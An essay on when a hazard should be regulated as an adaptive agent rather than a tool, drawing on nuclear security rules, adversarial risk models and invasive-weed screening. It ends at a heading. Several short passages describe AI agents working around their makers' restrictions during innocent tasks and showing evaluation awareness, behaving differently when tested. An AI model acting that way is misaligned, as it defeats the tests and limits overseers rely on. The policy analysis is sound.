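# When a Hazardous Technology Should Be Regulated as an Agent Rather Than a Tool

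## What safety rules assume about a hazard

Most safety laws, technical standards and inspections were developed for hazards that do not react to them. A flood or a corroding pipe is a passive hazard, meaning that its behaviour does not depend on the defences against it. A levee does push water onto neighbouring land, but the hydraulics that predict the flood also predict where that water will go, and building the levee brings no extra rain. A responsive hazard changes its behaviour when the defences change, whether by evolution, design or choice. For example, insects evolve resistance to a spray, and burglars try the back door when the owner bolts the front.

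AI agents are AI systems that plan and take sequences of actions through software or machines with little human involvement between steps. Regulators now have to decide whether ordinary product rules are enough for them. They may be, if such a system is only a complicated appliance. But if it can find ways around the restrictions its makers set, those rules will miss much of the danger. Nuclear regulators have for decades applied both rules that assume a hazard can get around restrictions and rules that assume it can't, on the same sites, and they have been fairly open about why they need both.

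### One power station, two sets of rules

A nuclear power station can release radioactive material because of an accident or a deliberate act. *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), a report from an expert group at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), distinguishes safety from security. Safety means preventing accidents and limiting their effects, where the cause may be an earthquake, a burst pipe, a power cut or an operator who misapplies a procedure. Security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts. People carry out malicious acts "with the intention to circumvent protective measures", whereas accidents involve no such intention.

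Protecting against accidents and protecting against attacks overlap a good deal. A concrete containment building keeps radiation in after an accident and also keeps attackers out. The IAEA group presumes that the acceptable level of risk is the same whether an accident or an attack causes the release, but that level is hard to determine.

To assess accident risk, engineers use failure records, such as roughly how often a given pump fails to start. They draw event trees, diagrams that follow an initial fault through each safeguard that might work or fail, and then use probabilistic risk assessment to put numbers on the branches. The US National Research Council's *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006) gives the usual calculation, which is to multiply the probability of each scenario by its consequences and add up the results for all the independent scenarios.

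$$\text{risk} = \sum_i p_i \times c_i$$

Design rules then add margin and redundancy. Under the "single failure criterion", a plant must keep its safety functions even when one set of equipment fails. The operator also defines a "design basis accident" and must show, using conservative assumptions, that it would cause no unacceptable radiological harm inside or outside the plant.

To plan for attackers, the same station starts from a description of an enemy, called the "design basis threat". The government writes this description, whereas the operator derives the design basis accident. The IAEA's *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* (2023) lists what the description covers: the number of attackers, their weapons and explosives, what they know, and whether they have help inside. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had such threats in its regulations since 1979.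 It requires plant owners to defend against them "with high assurance", where an accident rule might specify a frequency.

The description gets more specific over time. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reports that a 2007 revision added attackers "willing to kill or be killed", assault by boat and attack over the internet, but left out attack from the air. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2012) records that the revision also assumed attackers could split into several teams and enter at several points. Owners respond with guards, barriers and checks on staff, and must then show that these work together. A mock force from outside tries to reach the plant's vital area and simulate damage to a "target set", a combination of equipment that a saboteur would need to disable together. Since 2005, US law has required such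 an exercise at each plant at least once every three years.

### Why the accident method does not carry over

The NRC has never claimed that its accident risk figures cover sabotage. Its 1986 Safety Goals, which state how much risk from reactors the public should bear, apply only to accidents, as NRC staff later confirmed. When a citizens' group went to court to make the agency consider sabotage in an environmental review, the NRC argued that existing risk assessment techniques could not meaningfully measure the risk of sabotage. The court accepted this argument, according to Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*.

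The National Research Council explained that analysts can estimate industrial accidents because they have enough experience and data, but for terrorist attacks they have neither a complete list of scenarios nor a way to assign probabilities to them. The probabilities depend on the motives, skill and equipment of people the analyst doesn't know, and on how good the defences are. The dependence on defences is the most serious problem for the formula, and better data would not solve it. In accident analysis, a new safeguard lowers one number in the formula without changing the others, but with attackers it may change how often they try, which route they take, and whether they choose another target.

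A later committee was more hopeful about applying risk assessment to security. In the National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2016), it agreed that scenario lists would be incomplete and that estimates would be subjective and highly uncertain. Only 26 of some 140,000 entries in the Global Terrorism Database mentioned commercial nuclear facilities. But the committee thought that analysts could adapt the method by having experts supply likelihoods and by using event trees that change as defenders act and attackers adjust. It compared the state of the art to accident analysis in the early 1970s, when critics also called the probabilities unknowable. It also fairly objected that nobody knows whether the set of threats in the design basis threat is complete. An industry-led assessment of US plants had already found that a site could comply with the threat definition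 and still carry more than negligible risk.

The disagreement is about whether to use numbers, and much less about whether attackers resemble pumps. The committee's proposal works only if the analyst models an attacker who adapts, so the committee has in effect accepted that attackers differ from pumps, which is the point that matters here.

### Four assumptions and their opposites

Accident analysis depends on stable failure rates. If a type of valve has stuck once in every two thousand operations over thirty years, an engineer can expect about the same rate next year, with some allowance for wear. Attack rates can change suddenly. A station can go forty years without an attack and then face one because a group has changed its plans. Security planners therefore prepare for what an opponent could do, regardless of the record. This is partly why the IAEA group gives governments, which have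 intelligence services, the job of monitoring the threat and adjusting the required defences.

Engineers also trust tests, usually with good reason. A relief valve that opens at the correct pressure on the bench will open at that pressure in the plant, but people may behave differently when they are being tested. The drug-testing rules that the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would revise contain two precautions against this. Staff face tests at random, so that they cannot abstain just long enough to pass. The licensees, the companies that hold the plant licences, must also run "blind" checks on the laboratories, sending in samples of known content that look like all the rest. The adversarial assumption is that those being tested may behave well only because of the test.

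Safety rules also assume that failures are independent. Suppose that each of two backup pumps fails to start once in a thousand attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million. One flood can disable both pumps, so engineers put them in different rooms and buy different makes. But an attacker makes the failures coincide on purpose. For someone with a site plan and two explosive charges, the chance of destroying both pumps is close to the chance of reaching them, however rarely the pumps fail on their own. Redundancy still helps because it forces the attacker to hit several targets, but multiplying failure rates doesn't measure how much harder that makes the attack. A planner facing an opponent has to assume that failures will happen together, in whichever combination the defences cover worst.

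Accident rules also assume that safeguards do not provoke a response, an assumption so natural that it is rarely written down. Stronger foundations do not cause larger earthquakes, but a stronger fence may lead attackers to approach by the river or choose another site. The National Research Council expected terrorists to favour targets that they were likely to hit successfully, and it pointed to refineries and chemical plants as softer targets than spent fuel stores. The response can also be welcome, as when a safeguard deters an attack. Deterrence is the first line of defence in the IAEA group's scheme, and it has no equivalent in flood control.

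Safety staff share accounts of near misses so that other plants can avoid them, but security staff tell few people about weaknesses because an attacker could exploit them. These practices conflict over probabilistic safety analysis, which is meant to find the sequences of failures that would do the most damage. The IAEA group warned that a terrorist could use the analysis to find them too, so operators may have to withhold the details.

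Adversarial assumptions mean planning as if the hazard will find the weakest defence, may behave well only when tested, and must be contained until it has earned trust. The NRC proposal would apply a simple version of the last assumption at nuclear sites by letting a licensee escort certain unvetted construction workers around the site instead of enrolling them in its fitness-for-duty programme.

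Precautions like these are expensive, and in 2026 the NRC has been trying to reduce their cost. Its draft analysis estimates that the whole proposal, including drug testing, would save a net $561 million to $1.01 billion over thirty years, depending on the discount rate. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objected that owners could dramatically weaken their protection against attack. The savings estimate can't settle this dispute, because nobody can count the attacks that guards deterred.

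A separate decision in April is harder to reconcile with adversarial assumptions. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the commissioners voted to phase out NRC-led mock attacks by 2028. After that, each licensee will run a single exercise while NRC staff observe. The agency's staff had recommended two exercises, with the option for licensees to take a larger part in writing the scenario. A company that runs its own mock attack has an interest in the result, and an observer is a weaker check on that interest than an outside opponent.

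### Tools, agents and people with bad intentions

Safety rules treat a system as a tool when they assume it does only what its design and its user make it do. They treat it as an agent when they assume it chooses actions to reach a goal, and so can find ways around obstacles. These terms describe ways of regulating and do not exactly match the two kinds of hazard, because some responsive hazards choose nothing. For example, a population of insects can become resistant to a spray without any insect having a plan.

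A passive hazard in hostile hands can easily be mistaken for a responsive one. When someone steals a cylinder of chlorine, only the thief reacts to safeguards. The NRC has rules to guard against such people for the larger quantities of radioactive material. *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026), an NRC proposal to trim those rules, still ties the level of protection to the current threat environment, in which the threat is people. A reactor is also a passive hazard, even though it has guards and undergoes mock attacks. One way to tell the two kinds of hazard apart is to imagine that every ill-intentioned person has vanished. The chlorine would then need only good valves and a ventilated shed, but resistant insects would go on evolving, and an AI agent that works around its restrictions in pursuit of an innocent task would go on doing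 so. One AI system can raise both problems, since a criminal can also misuse it, and locking out the criminal doesn't stop the system from working around its restrictions.

Three further questions tend to run together whenever someone calls a machine an agent. Philosophers ask whether it really is one. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, answer that agency comes in degrees along at least seven dimensions. A system may, to a greater or lesser extent:

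- represent its surroundings and itself
- have goals and direct resources towards them
- attach expected values to the things it could do
- choose between them
- plan and monitor sequences of action
- learn when results differ from expectations
- do all this without outside control

On this view, a sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle has a little agency, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. A grain of sand carried by the current has none, even if it follows the same path as the larva. Chai and Railton treat consciousness as separate from agency, and see little reason to think that existing AI agents have subjective experience.

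Safety planners ask whether treating the system as an agent would give better protection, and that question can have a different answer. A robot vacuum cleaner has some agency on the Chai and Railton scale but doesn't need a design basis threat. A system with a much weaker claim to real agency could still warrant adversarial assumptions if it reliably gets past obstacles and can then do serious harm. Planners need to know how the system behaves when it meets a safeguard.

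Finally, lawyers ask who is responsible for the harm. Treating something as an agent does not transfer that responsibility to it. The saboteurs in a design basis threat are agents, but the plant operator still has the prime responsibility for keeping them out, at least up to the threat that the government has defined. The same could hold for a company that deploys an AI agent. A court might expect more of whoever deployed the system if it is better able to work out for itself how to reach a goal.

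It is hard to tell from human attackers which features call for adversarial assumptions, because they have all of them at once. Other hazards have only some. Invasive species and resistant pests evolve and self-propagate, meaning they reproduce and spread without further human action, but they have no intentions. Malware carries out its author's aims and can continue to do so after the author has lost control of it. Autonomous weapons select targets themselves, usually within a mission that someone else has set. AI agents are the most similar to human attackers, since they work out their own route to a goal. Unlike a relief valve on a test bench, they may also show evaluation awareness, meaning they recognize or suspect that someone is testing them.

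## How risk calculations change when the hazard responds to defences

Attacks can fail, so terrorism analysts usually split the probability in the accident formula in two, as in the version that Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, give as a common expression of homeland security risk:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{attack}) \times P(\text{success, given an attack}) \times \text{consequence}$$

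Suppose a port has a one in ten chance of attack each year, an attack would succeed half the time, and a successful attack would cost $200 million. The risk is then $10 million a year. A fence that halves the chance of success appears to save $5 million a year, which the port can compare with the price of the fence.

The comparison is sound as long as the one in ten stays where it is. If the fence sends the attackers to an unfenced port along the coast, where they would succeed half the time and do the same damage, the country has saved nothing. If the fence makes them give up, it has saved the full $10 million. An analyst who leaves the probability of attack alone will get $5 million in every case. With $d$ standing for the defences at all the sites together, and $d_i$ for those at site $i$, the formula should really be:

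$$R(d) = \sum_i p_i(d) \times s_i(d_i) \times c_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of an attack on site $i$, $s_i$ is its chance of success and $c_i$ is the damage. The probability $p_i$ is constant for a passive hazard such as a flood, but for an attacker it depends on the defences at every site, including sites the analyst may not be responsible for.

*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) models an attacker who responds to defences. In the simplest case, a defender divides resources between two sites, and the attacker sees the result and chooses the site where the target's value multiplied by the chance of success is higher. The defender can only guess how much the attacker values each site. Strengthening one site makes an attack on the other more likely, so a site can be "too secure". If the defender cannot improve a weak but valuable site, throwing resources away may be better than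 adding them to a site that is already strong.

Bier also imagines a technology that makes buildings invulnerable but is so expensive that only those over 100 storeys get it. If attackers switch to buildings of 99 storeys, the owners of the tallest buildings are protected but society gains very little. Owners who decide alone tend to overspend on defence because each benefits from diverting the attacker to a neighbour.

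Better defences can either increase or reduce an attacker's effort. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) models attackers who choose how much effort to make as well as where to make it. When defences improve, they can try harder to make up for the lower chance of success, or try less because attacking is no longer worth the effort.

### Forecasts that attackers can read

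Attackers may respond to the risk analysis too. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe a defender whose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attackers know the ranking. They skip the top two, which the defender has probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which would probably fail, and choose the third. The forecast is self-defeating because the attackers, knowing the ranking, will not carry out the attacks that the experts thought most likely.

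The same ranking could also be self-fulfilling. If the attackers have little idea what would work, they may attempt whatever the defender's analysis ranks highest. Brown and Cox point out that a random number generator would then do as well as the experts. The same expert analysis can therefore be completely right or completely wrong, depending on how attackers respond to it.

*Danger Zone*, a review of terrorism risk methods from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, objects that this kind of criticism assumes attackers know how analysts assign their probabilities. It also argues that the criticism, taken to its conclusion, would mean nobody should calculate probabilities at all. The objection about what attackers know is a reasonable answer to the two stories about rankings, which wouldn't work if the rankings were kept secret. But it doesn't answer Brown and Cox's main example, in which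 the attackers see none of the defender's analysis.

### What the attackers find out first

In that example, attackers have the resources for plan A or plan B but not both. Everyone agrees that A has a 30% chance of success and B a 60% chance, and that without protection a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can either protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack under that plan to 100,000, or protect partly against both, which cuts the deaths to 200,000 under either plan. The attackers care only about succeeding, so they choose the plan more likely to work.

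A standard analysis predicts plan B and recommends defending against B alone. This saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), while splitting the defence saves 480,000 (0.6 × 800,000). The recommendation is correct if the attackers know no more than the defender.

Now suppose that they can research B before committing themselves, and find out for certain whether it will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case they use it and succeed. Otherwise they switch to A, with its 30% chance. Defending only against B still saves 540,000 lives, because it does nothing in the cases where they switch. Splitting the defence now saves more:

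$$0.6 \times 800{,}000 + 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 800{,}000 = 576{,}000$$

Which defence is better therefore depends on research that the defender may never hear about. The experts' figures of 30% and 60% were correct, so better-calibrated experts would have made the same mistake.

Brown and Cox also consider attackers who can research both plans fully, and who use A if both turn out to work. The probability of an attack by plan A is then 30%, the probability of an attack by plan B is 42%, and 28% of the time there is no attack. Their figures imply these expected deaths:

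| What the attackers can research | No defence | Defend against B only | Split the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Plan B | 720,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both plans | 720,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which row applies can choose the defence with the least bad worst case, an approach called robust optimisation, which Brown and Cox recommend. Here that defence is splitting, which would lead to 60,000 more deaths if the attackers knew nothing, but 198,000 fewer if they could research both plans. The bottom row doesn't have the fewest expected deaths, because although the attackers make fewer attempts, they no longer waste any on plans that fail. Brown and Cox call it the lowest risk to the defender because it is the only row where there might be no attack.

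These attackers respond to what they learn, not to the defences, which reduce deaths without changing the chance of success. Suppose instead that the attackers do no research, can see the defences and want to kill as many people as possible. If the defender protects only against B, the attackers switch to A and kill an expected 300,000 people. If the defender splits protection between A and B, the attackers stay with B and kill an expected 120,000. Splitting is now much better, even though the attackers have no private information.

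Records of past attacks may not help either. Brown and Cox invent a history in which method B is easier than method A for both elite and ordinary attackers, but has a lower overall success rate. Attacks by method A succeeded 505 times out of 1,100 (46%), and attacks by method B 110 times out of 1,011 (11%). Elite attackers used A for almost all of their attempts and succeeded half the time, but they succeeded in ten of their eleven attempts at B. Ordinary attackers succeeded in 5% of attempts at A and 10% at B. The overall rate for B is lower only because the weaker group made most of the attempts at it. (Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.) If the defender strengthens its defences against A and pushes attackers towards B, each group's success rate will roughly double.

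### The case for keeping the probabilities

Ezell and colleagues had defended probabilistic methods a year before Brown and Cox attacked them. A National Research Council committee had criticised the US Department of Homeland Security for using event trees and estimated attack probabilities to assess bioterrorism. Ezell and colleagues replied that a probability is always a measure of belief, so an analyst can assign one to a terrorist's actions as well as to a valve's failure. In their view, analysts should estimate the probability of attack given the present defences, and estimate it again when the defences change. They saw "no fundamental difference" between this and the way engineers condition their estimates on what they know about a machine.

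Ezell and colleagues considered how terrorists might adapt to defences. They cited work on shoulder-fired missiles in which analysts judged that countermeasures on airliners would strongly deter attacks. But nobody can be sure that terrorists have noticed a new defence, or that they care about it. The researchers therefore suggested showing officials the revised risks next to the original ones.

The best argument for expressing a threat as a numerical probability is clarity. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant a chance of about 65%. The State Department had taken the phrase to mean a much lower chance, and when Kent asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Officials will act on some estimate of the threat even if nobody writes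 it down as a number, and writing it down at least lets others challenge it.

The exchange continued in *Risk Analysis*, where Ezell wrote in a letter that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have. Ezell also complained about toy examples, and they replied that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. That is logically correct, and it disproves the claim that the usual formula is always a safe guide, but it doesn't show how often the formula goes wrong in practice.

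Re-estimating attack probabilities for every defence under consideration closes much of the gap between the two sides. Analysts who got these probabilities right would choose the same defence as a game theorist with the same information. But they would have to think through how the attackers would respond each time, which is most of what game theorists do. Ezell and colleagues allow for this by including a decision tree in which the defender's choices influence the probability of attack. The two sides still disagree about where the probabilities should come from. Brown and Cox think that experts forecast adversaries slightly worse than random guessing would, which is a strong claim to base a policy on. Game theorists must assume that they know what the attackers want, and Ezell and colleagues warned that they may solve the wrong game.

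The methods give the same recommendation whenever the hazard's response can't change which defence is best. Brown and Cox describe a case where the attackers' research is too weak to change their choice of plan. It might move their estimate for plan B to 80% or 40%, and for plan A to 35% or 25%. B's lowest estimate is still above A's highest, so the attackers use B and the standard recommendation holds. The methods are also more likely to give the same recommendation on measures that help whatever the cause, such as hospital capacity or spare transformers. Zhuang and Bier found that hardening targets becomes less cost-effective as the number of targets grows, because attackers can switch to others, and that this favours all-hazards measures and protection against natural disasters.

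### Concentrate against chance, spread against strategy

For defences that must be placed at particular sites, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, worked out the best allocation when each unit of resources reduces the damage by a fixed amount. A defender facing a chance hazard should concentrate resources on the sites where they reduce expected damage the most, while one facing a strategic opponent should spread them to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable site. Both allocations differ from the common practice of dividing resources proportionally.

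These invented numbers illustrate their result. A defender has 40 units of defence and two sites, a large one worth 100 and a small one worth 80. Each unit of defence removes one unit of loss from the site where the defender puts it. If the hazard strikes by chance, it hits the large site with probability 0.7 and the small one with probability 0.3.

Against chance, a unit of defence saves 0.7 at the large site and only 0.3 at the small one, so all 40 units should go to the large site. The losses there fall to 60, and the expected loss is:

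$$0.7 \times 60 + 0.3 \times 80 = 66$$

A strategist who saw the same defences would attack the small site, causing a loss of 80. The defender can prevent this by giving 30 units to the large site and 10 to the small one. A strike on either site would then cause a loss of 70, whatever guides it.

| Units at large site / small site | Expected loss against chance | Loss against a strategist |
|---|---|---|
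| 40 / 0 | 66 | 80 |
| 30 / 10 | 70 | 70 |
| About 22 / 18, in proportion to value | 73 | 78 |

The proportional split does worse than 30/10 against both kinds of hazard, although it looks fair. If the small site were worth only 50, the same defence would be best against random and strategic hazards. All 40 units would go to the large site, because even with that protection a hit there would do the most damage.

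Spreading defences in this sense means reducing the worst exposures towards the level of the rest, not giving every target a share. Bier found that a central defender with a very large number of equally valuable targets should not harden any of them, because each is too unlikely to be attacked to justify the cost.

### How sure a planner needs to be

Often nobody knows whether the hazard will respond. Let $q$ be the probability that it is strategic. Putting everything at the large site then has an expected loss of $66(1-q) + 80q$, or $66 + 14q$. The 30/10 split has a loss of 70 whatever happens. Spreading is therefore better when

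$$66 + 14q > 70, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q > \tfrac{4}{14} \approx 29\%$$

The best allocation changes from 40/0 to 30/10 once the probability $q$ that the hazard is strategic passes 29%, so the planner can have reason to switch even when the hazard is probably not strategic. Because every unit of defence removes the same amount of loss, the best choice jumps from one plan to the other, and no allocation in between ever does better than both.

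The 4 and the 14 have a general meaning. Planning for a strategist when the hazard is only chance is a false alarm, and here it costs 4 (70 instead of 66). Planning for chance when the hazard is strategic is a miss, and it costs 10 (80 instead of 70). If $F$ is the cost of a false alarm and $M$ the cost of a miss, spreading has an expected extra cost of $(1-q)F$ and concentrating has one of $qM$. Spreading is better when $qM$ is larger than $(1-q)F$, which gives

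$$q > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

The same reasoning applies to any decision about whether to regulate a system as an agent. Here $F$ is the waste from imposing stricter rules on a system that would never have found a way around ordinary ones, and $M$ is the additional harm from having only ordinary rules in place when a system does find a way around them.

Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, made a similar comparison using estimates for 47 US urban areas and a budget of $675 million, the amount those areas received in federal security grants in 2004. In one version, the non-strategic attacker is equally likely to hit New York or Chicago and never attacks anywhere else. A defender who expects this attacker spends the whole budget on those two cities, which reduces the expected property loss from an attack on either to about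 $7.5 million but leaves San Francisco exposed to a loss of $57 million. A defender who expects a strategic attacker divides the budget among six cities so that the expected loss from an attack on any of them is about $21 million.

With these figures, a false alarm costs $13.4 million and a miss $36.1 million, so by the break-even formula, planning for the strategist is better once $q$ exceeds 27%. Shan and Zhuang report this threshold as a 73% chance that the attacker is not strategic. The case for game theory was weaker here than in the other eleven combinations in their main analysis. When they varied the budget between nothing and $2 billion, their threshold never fell below 58%, although they acknowledge that it can be under 50% in extreme cases.

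The 2004 grants followed neither plan. New York had more than half of the expected property losses but received 7% of the money. Fresno had expected losses of $200,000 and received $7 million.

It is an extreme assumption that the attacker always finds the worst remaining site, and a miss leads to less damage when the attacker is weaker. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) reports simulations in which guards protect ten wildlife sites. An attacker who was indifferent to risk always chose a single target. As the attacker became more averse to risk, it spread its attacks, and with the simpler patrol schedules the probability that it would choose its most likely target fell to 27% and then to 18%. In the two-site example, an attacker who tossed a coin would do 70 units of damage under either plan, so the miss would add no damage and the defender would have no reason to spread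 its defences.

False alarms also do little harm in these models because the budget is fixed and the only waste comes from misplaced defences. Planning for an adversary usually requires extra guards and testing, and causes delay. If these added three units to the loss under the 30/10 split, a false alarm and a miss would each lose 7 units, and the break-even probability that the hazard is strategic would rise from 29% to 50%. If they added ten units, the split would never be worthwhile. The threshold falls sharply when a miss would be catastrophic. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, a 1% chance that the hazard is strategic is enough to justify planning for an adversary, although a planner with imperfect tests may find it hard to tell 1% from zero.

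## Living organisms: hazards that spread and evolve without intent

Weeds and insects are responsive hazards, but they cannot read a defender's plans, so models of strategic attackers do not fit them. Living things reproduce, so a single plant that gets past a safeguard can become millions even if the safeguard never fails again. Populations also evolve. When a poison kills most of the insects in a field, the survivors pass on any inherited traits that helped them survive. Governments have written rules to deal with reproduction and evolution that would make little sense for a chemical or a dam.

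### Why delay is expensive

A weed reproduces as it spreads, whereas solvent leaking from a tank may spread a long way but never exceeds the amount the tank held. Suppose a weed occupies one hectare, doubles its area every year and costs $1,000 a hectare to clear. Clearing it would cost $1,000 now, $32,000 in five years and about $1 million in ten.

Growth slows once the weed has filled most of the land that suits it. Ecologists often describe this with a logistic curve:

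$$z(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (\gamma - 1)e^{-\alpha t}}$$

Here $z$ is the population as a share of the maximum the habitat can hold, $\gamma$ is that maximum divided by the founding population, $\alpha$ is the initial growth rate and $t$ is the time since arrival. If the habitat can hold 10,000 times the founding population and $\alpha$ is 0.15 per year, the population takes about 47 years to reach a tenth of its maximum and only another 29 to reach nine-tenths.

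Ahmed, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting future damage costs of non‐native species*, combined this curve with estimates of the damage at each population density for five mammal species introduced to Japan. Damage from raccoons and nutria rose progressively as their numbers grew. Damage from mongooses, masked palm civets and Pallas' squirrels stayed small until the population passed a threshold, then rose steeply. Costs began to surge 40 to 80 years after a species was first recorded. Soto, Courtois and colleagues (2025), in *Using species ranges and macroeconomic data to fill the gap*, found a similar delay in a worldwide sample of 162 invasive species, with damage peaking about 46 years after arrival. Control is therefore cheapest in the early decades, when there is little damage to justify the expense.

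Governments have often been slow to manage biological invasions. Cuthbert, Diagne and colleagues (2022), in *Biological invasion costs reveal insufficient proactive management worldwide*, estimated that delays have added about $1.2 trillion to the cost of invasions, compared with managing them immediately. For *Aedes* mosquitoes, which carry dengue and yellow fever, Ahmed, Hudgins and colleagues (2022), in *Managing biological invasions*, put the long-term cost of never acting at $32.31 billion, more than seven times the cost of the delay that did occur. Both figures depend on a model of what would have happened otherwise, so they are better evidence that delay raises costs than of the size of the increase.

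Eradication does work when a population is small and isolated. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) reviews the science of nature loss for its member governments. Its *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023) reports that 88% of eradication attempts on 998 islands over the past century succeeded, especially those against vertebrates. That figure somewhat overstates how well eradication works, because managers tend to attempt it where they expect it to succeed. A follow-up article, *Curbing the major and growing threats from invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2024), describes success rates as extremely low for widespread species on continents and eradication as almost impossible at sea. For agricultural weeds, eradication is usually feasible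 below one hectare, has succeeded in a quarter to a third of attempts between one and 1,000 hectares, and is unlikely beyond that.

The total cost of biological invasions is large but very uncertain. The IPBES assessment puts the worldwide cost in 2019 at more than $423 billion, of which only 8% was spending on management, and finds that costs have quadrupled every decade since 1970. Later estimates are hard to compare with this one. Soto and colleagues started from $127 billion in reported costs for their 162 species between 1960 and 2022. Adding estimates for countries that had the species but had reported no costs raised the total to $784 billion, or about $12 billion a year, with a range from $228 billion to $5 trillion. (Science Media Centre Spain reported a total of about $2.2 trillion when the study first appeared, before an *Author Correction* (2025).) *Global extrapolation drastically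 increases estimated economic costs of biological invasions*, by Caetano, Angulo and colleagues, covered 1,419 species and estimated $10.3 trillion for 1970 to 2020, or about $200 billion a year. A regulator doesn't need an agreed total, because the case for acting early depends on how costs grow.

### Why the rules act at the border

Eradication gets harder each year an organism spreads, so the IPBES assessment ranks prevention and preparedness as the most cost-effective options. Inspection alone can't prevent much. *The fruit and vegetable import pathway for potential invasive pest arrivals* reports that inspectors typically examine about 2% of each shipment, adjusted for perceived risk and workload.

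Insects and plant diseases mostly arrive by accident in traded goods. Weeds are easier to screen because people usually import them on purpose, so a government can decide whether to admit a plant before anyone ships it. *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways* (Lonsdale, 2010) cites a finding that 67% of the plant species that have gone wild in Australia came in as ornamentals or for agriculture.

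A country that keeps out a weed makes its neighbours safer, because the weed cannot reach them from there, whereas defences in Bier's models could divert an attacker to a neighbour. Much of the benefit of keeping a weed out goes to other countries, so each country has reason to spend too little. The IPBES assessment found that 83% of countries have no national legislation specifically on invasive species and that 45% do not invest in managing them. It also warned that weak border controls in one country undermine those in others.

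### Australia's weed test

Australia used to let in any plant that was not on a prohibited list, including plants nobody had thought to ban. According to the Department of Agriculture, a review committee found that this did too little to reduce the introduction of new weeds, and recommended a list of permitted plants instead. A permitted list keeps a plant out until somebody has assessed it. This applies the adversarial rule of containing a hazard until there is reason to trust it, even though plants have no intentions.

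The Australian Department of Agriculture's *Weed Risk Assessment system* sets out how the assessment works. An assessor answers up to 49 questions about the plant's history and distribution, its undesirable traits, and its biology and ecology. Most answers add or subtract a point. A typical question scores 1 for yes, −1 for no and 0 for unknown, although some answers change the weight of others. For example, a plant gains a point if its seeds float and another if it tolerates or benefits from cutting, but it loses three if it is highly domesticated. The total determines the outcome:

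| Score | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Accept |
| 1 to 6 | Reject, pending further evaluation |
| Above 6 | Reject |

Paul Pheloung developed the system at the Western Australian Department of Agriculture. He and his collaborators set these thresholds by trying it on 370 species already growing in Australia. In *Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies* (2008), Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues compared its results there with those from six other places, including Hawaii, Florida and the Czech Republic. On average, the system correctly identified 90% of major invaders and 70% of non-invaders.

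### What 90% accuracy is worth

These percentages describe how the test classifies plants whose status is already known, but a quarantine officer has to judge how likely a rejected plant is to be an invader. That depends on the base rate, the share of all proposed imports that would become invaders if Australia let them in. *When to ignore advice* (Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune, 1999) argued that this share is so low that false alarms would far outnumber correct warnings.

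Take a base rate of 2% and 1,000 proposed plants, and suppose that Australia keeps out every plant the test does not clear.

| | Would invade | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 18 | 294 | 312 |
| Accepted | 2 | 686 | 688 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The test rejects 18 of the 20 invaders and 30% of the 980 harmless plants, so only 18 of the 312 rejected plants, about 6%, would have invaded. Smith (1999), in *Studies on Weed Risk Assessment*, concluded that the system does not reliably predict weeds once the base rate is taken into account, and that far more harmless plants would be prohibited than its designers had expected.

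Being wrong about 94% of the plants it rejects doesn't make the test useless. Let $M$ be the cost of admitting an invader and $F$ the benefit lost by turning away a harmless plant. Compared with admitting everything, the test saves $18M$ and loses $294F$, so using it pays when

$$\frac{M}{F} > \frac{294}{18} \approx 16$$

This is the earlier break-even formula with the 6% as the probability of danger. Banning every new plant would also stop the two invaders that the test misses, but it would exclude 686 more harmless plants, so a ban is better than testing only when an invasion costs more than 343 times as much as a lost import. The test is worth using when that ratio is between 16 and 343. Below 16, Australia should admit every new plant without testing.

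The lower limit depends heavily on the base rate, which nobody knows well. Published estimates of that rate range from 0.01% to 17%, and the highest is for pasture plants in northern Australia.

| Base rate | Share of rejected plants that would invade | Cost ratio above which the test beats admitting everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 3,333 |
| 2% | 6% | 16 |
| 5% | 14% | 6 |
| 17% | 38% | 1.6 |

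### Do invasions cost that much?

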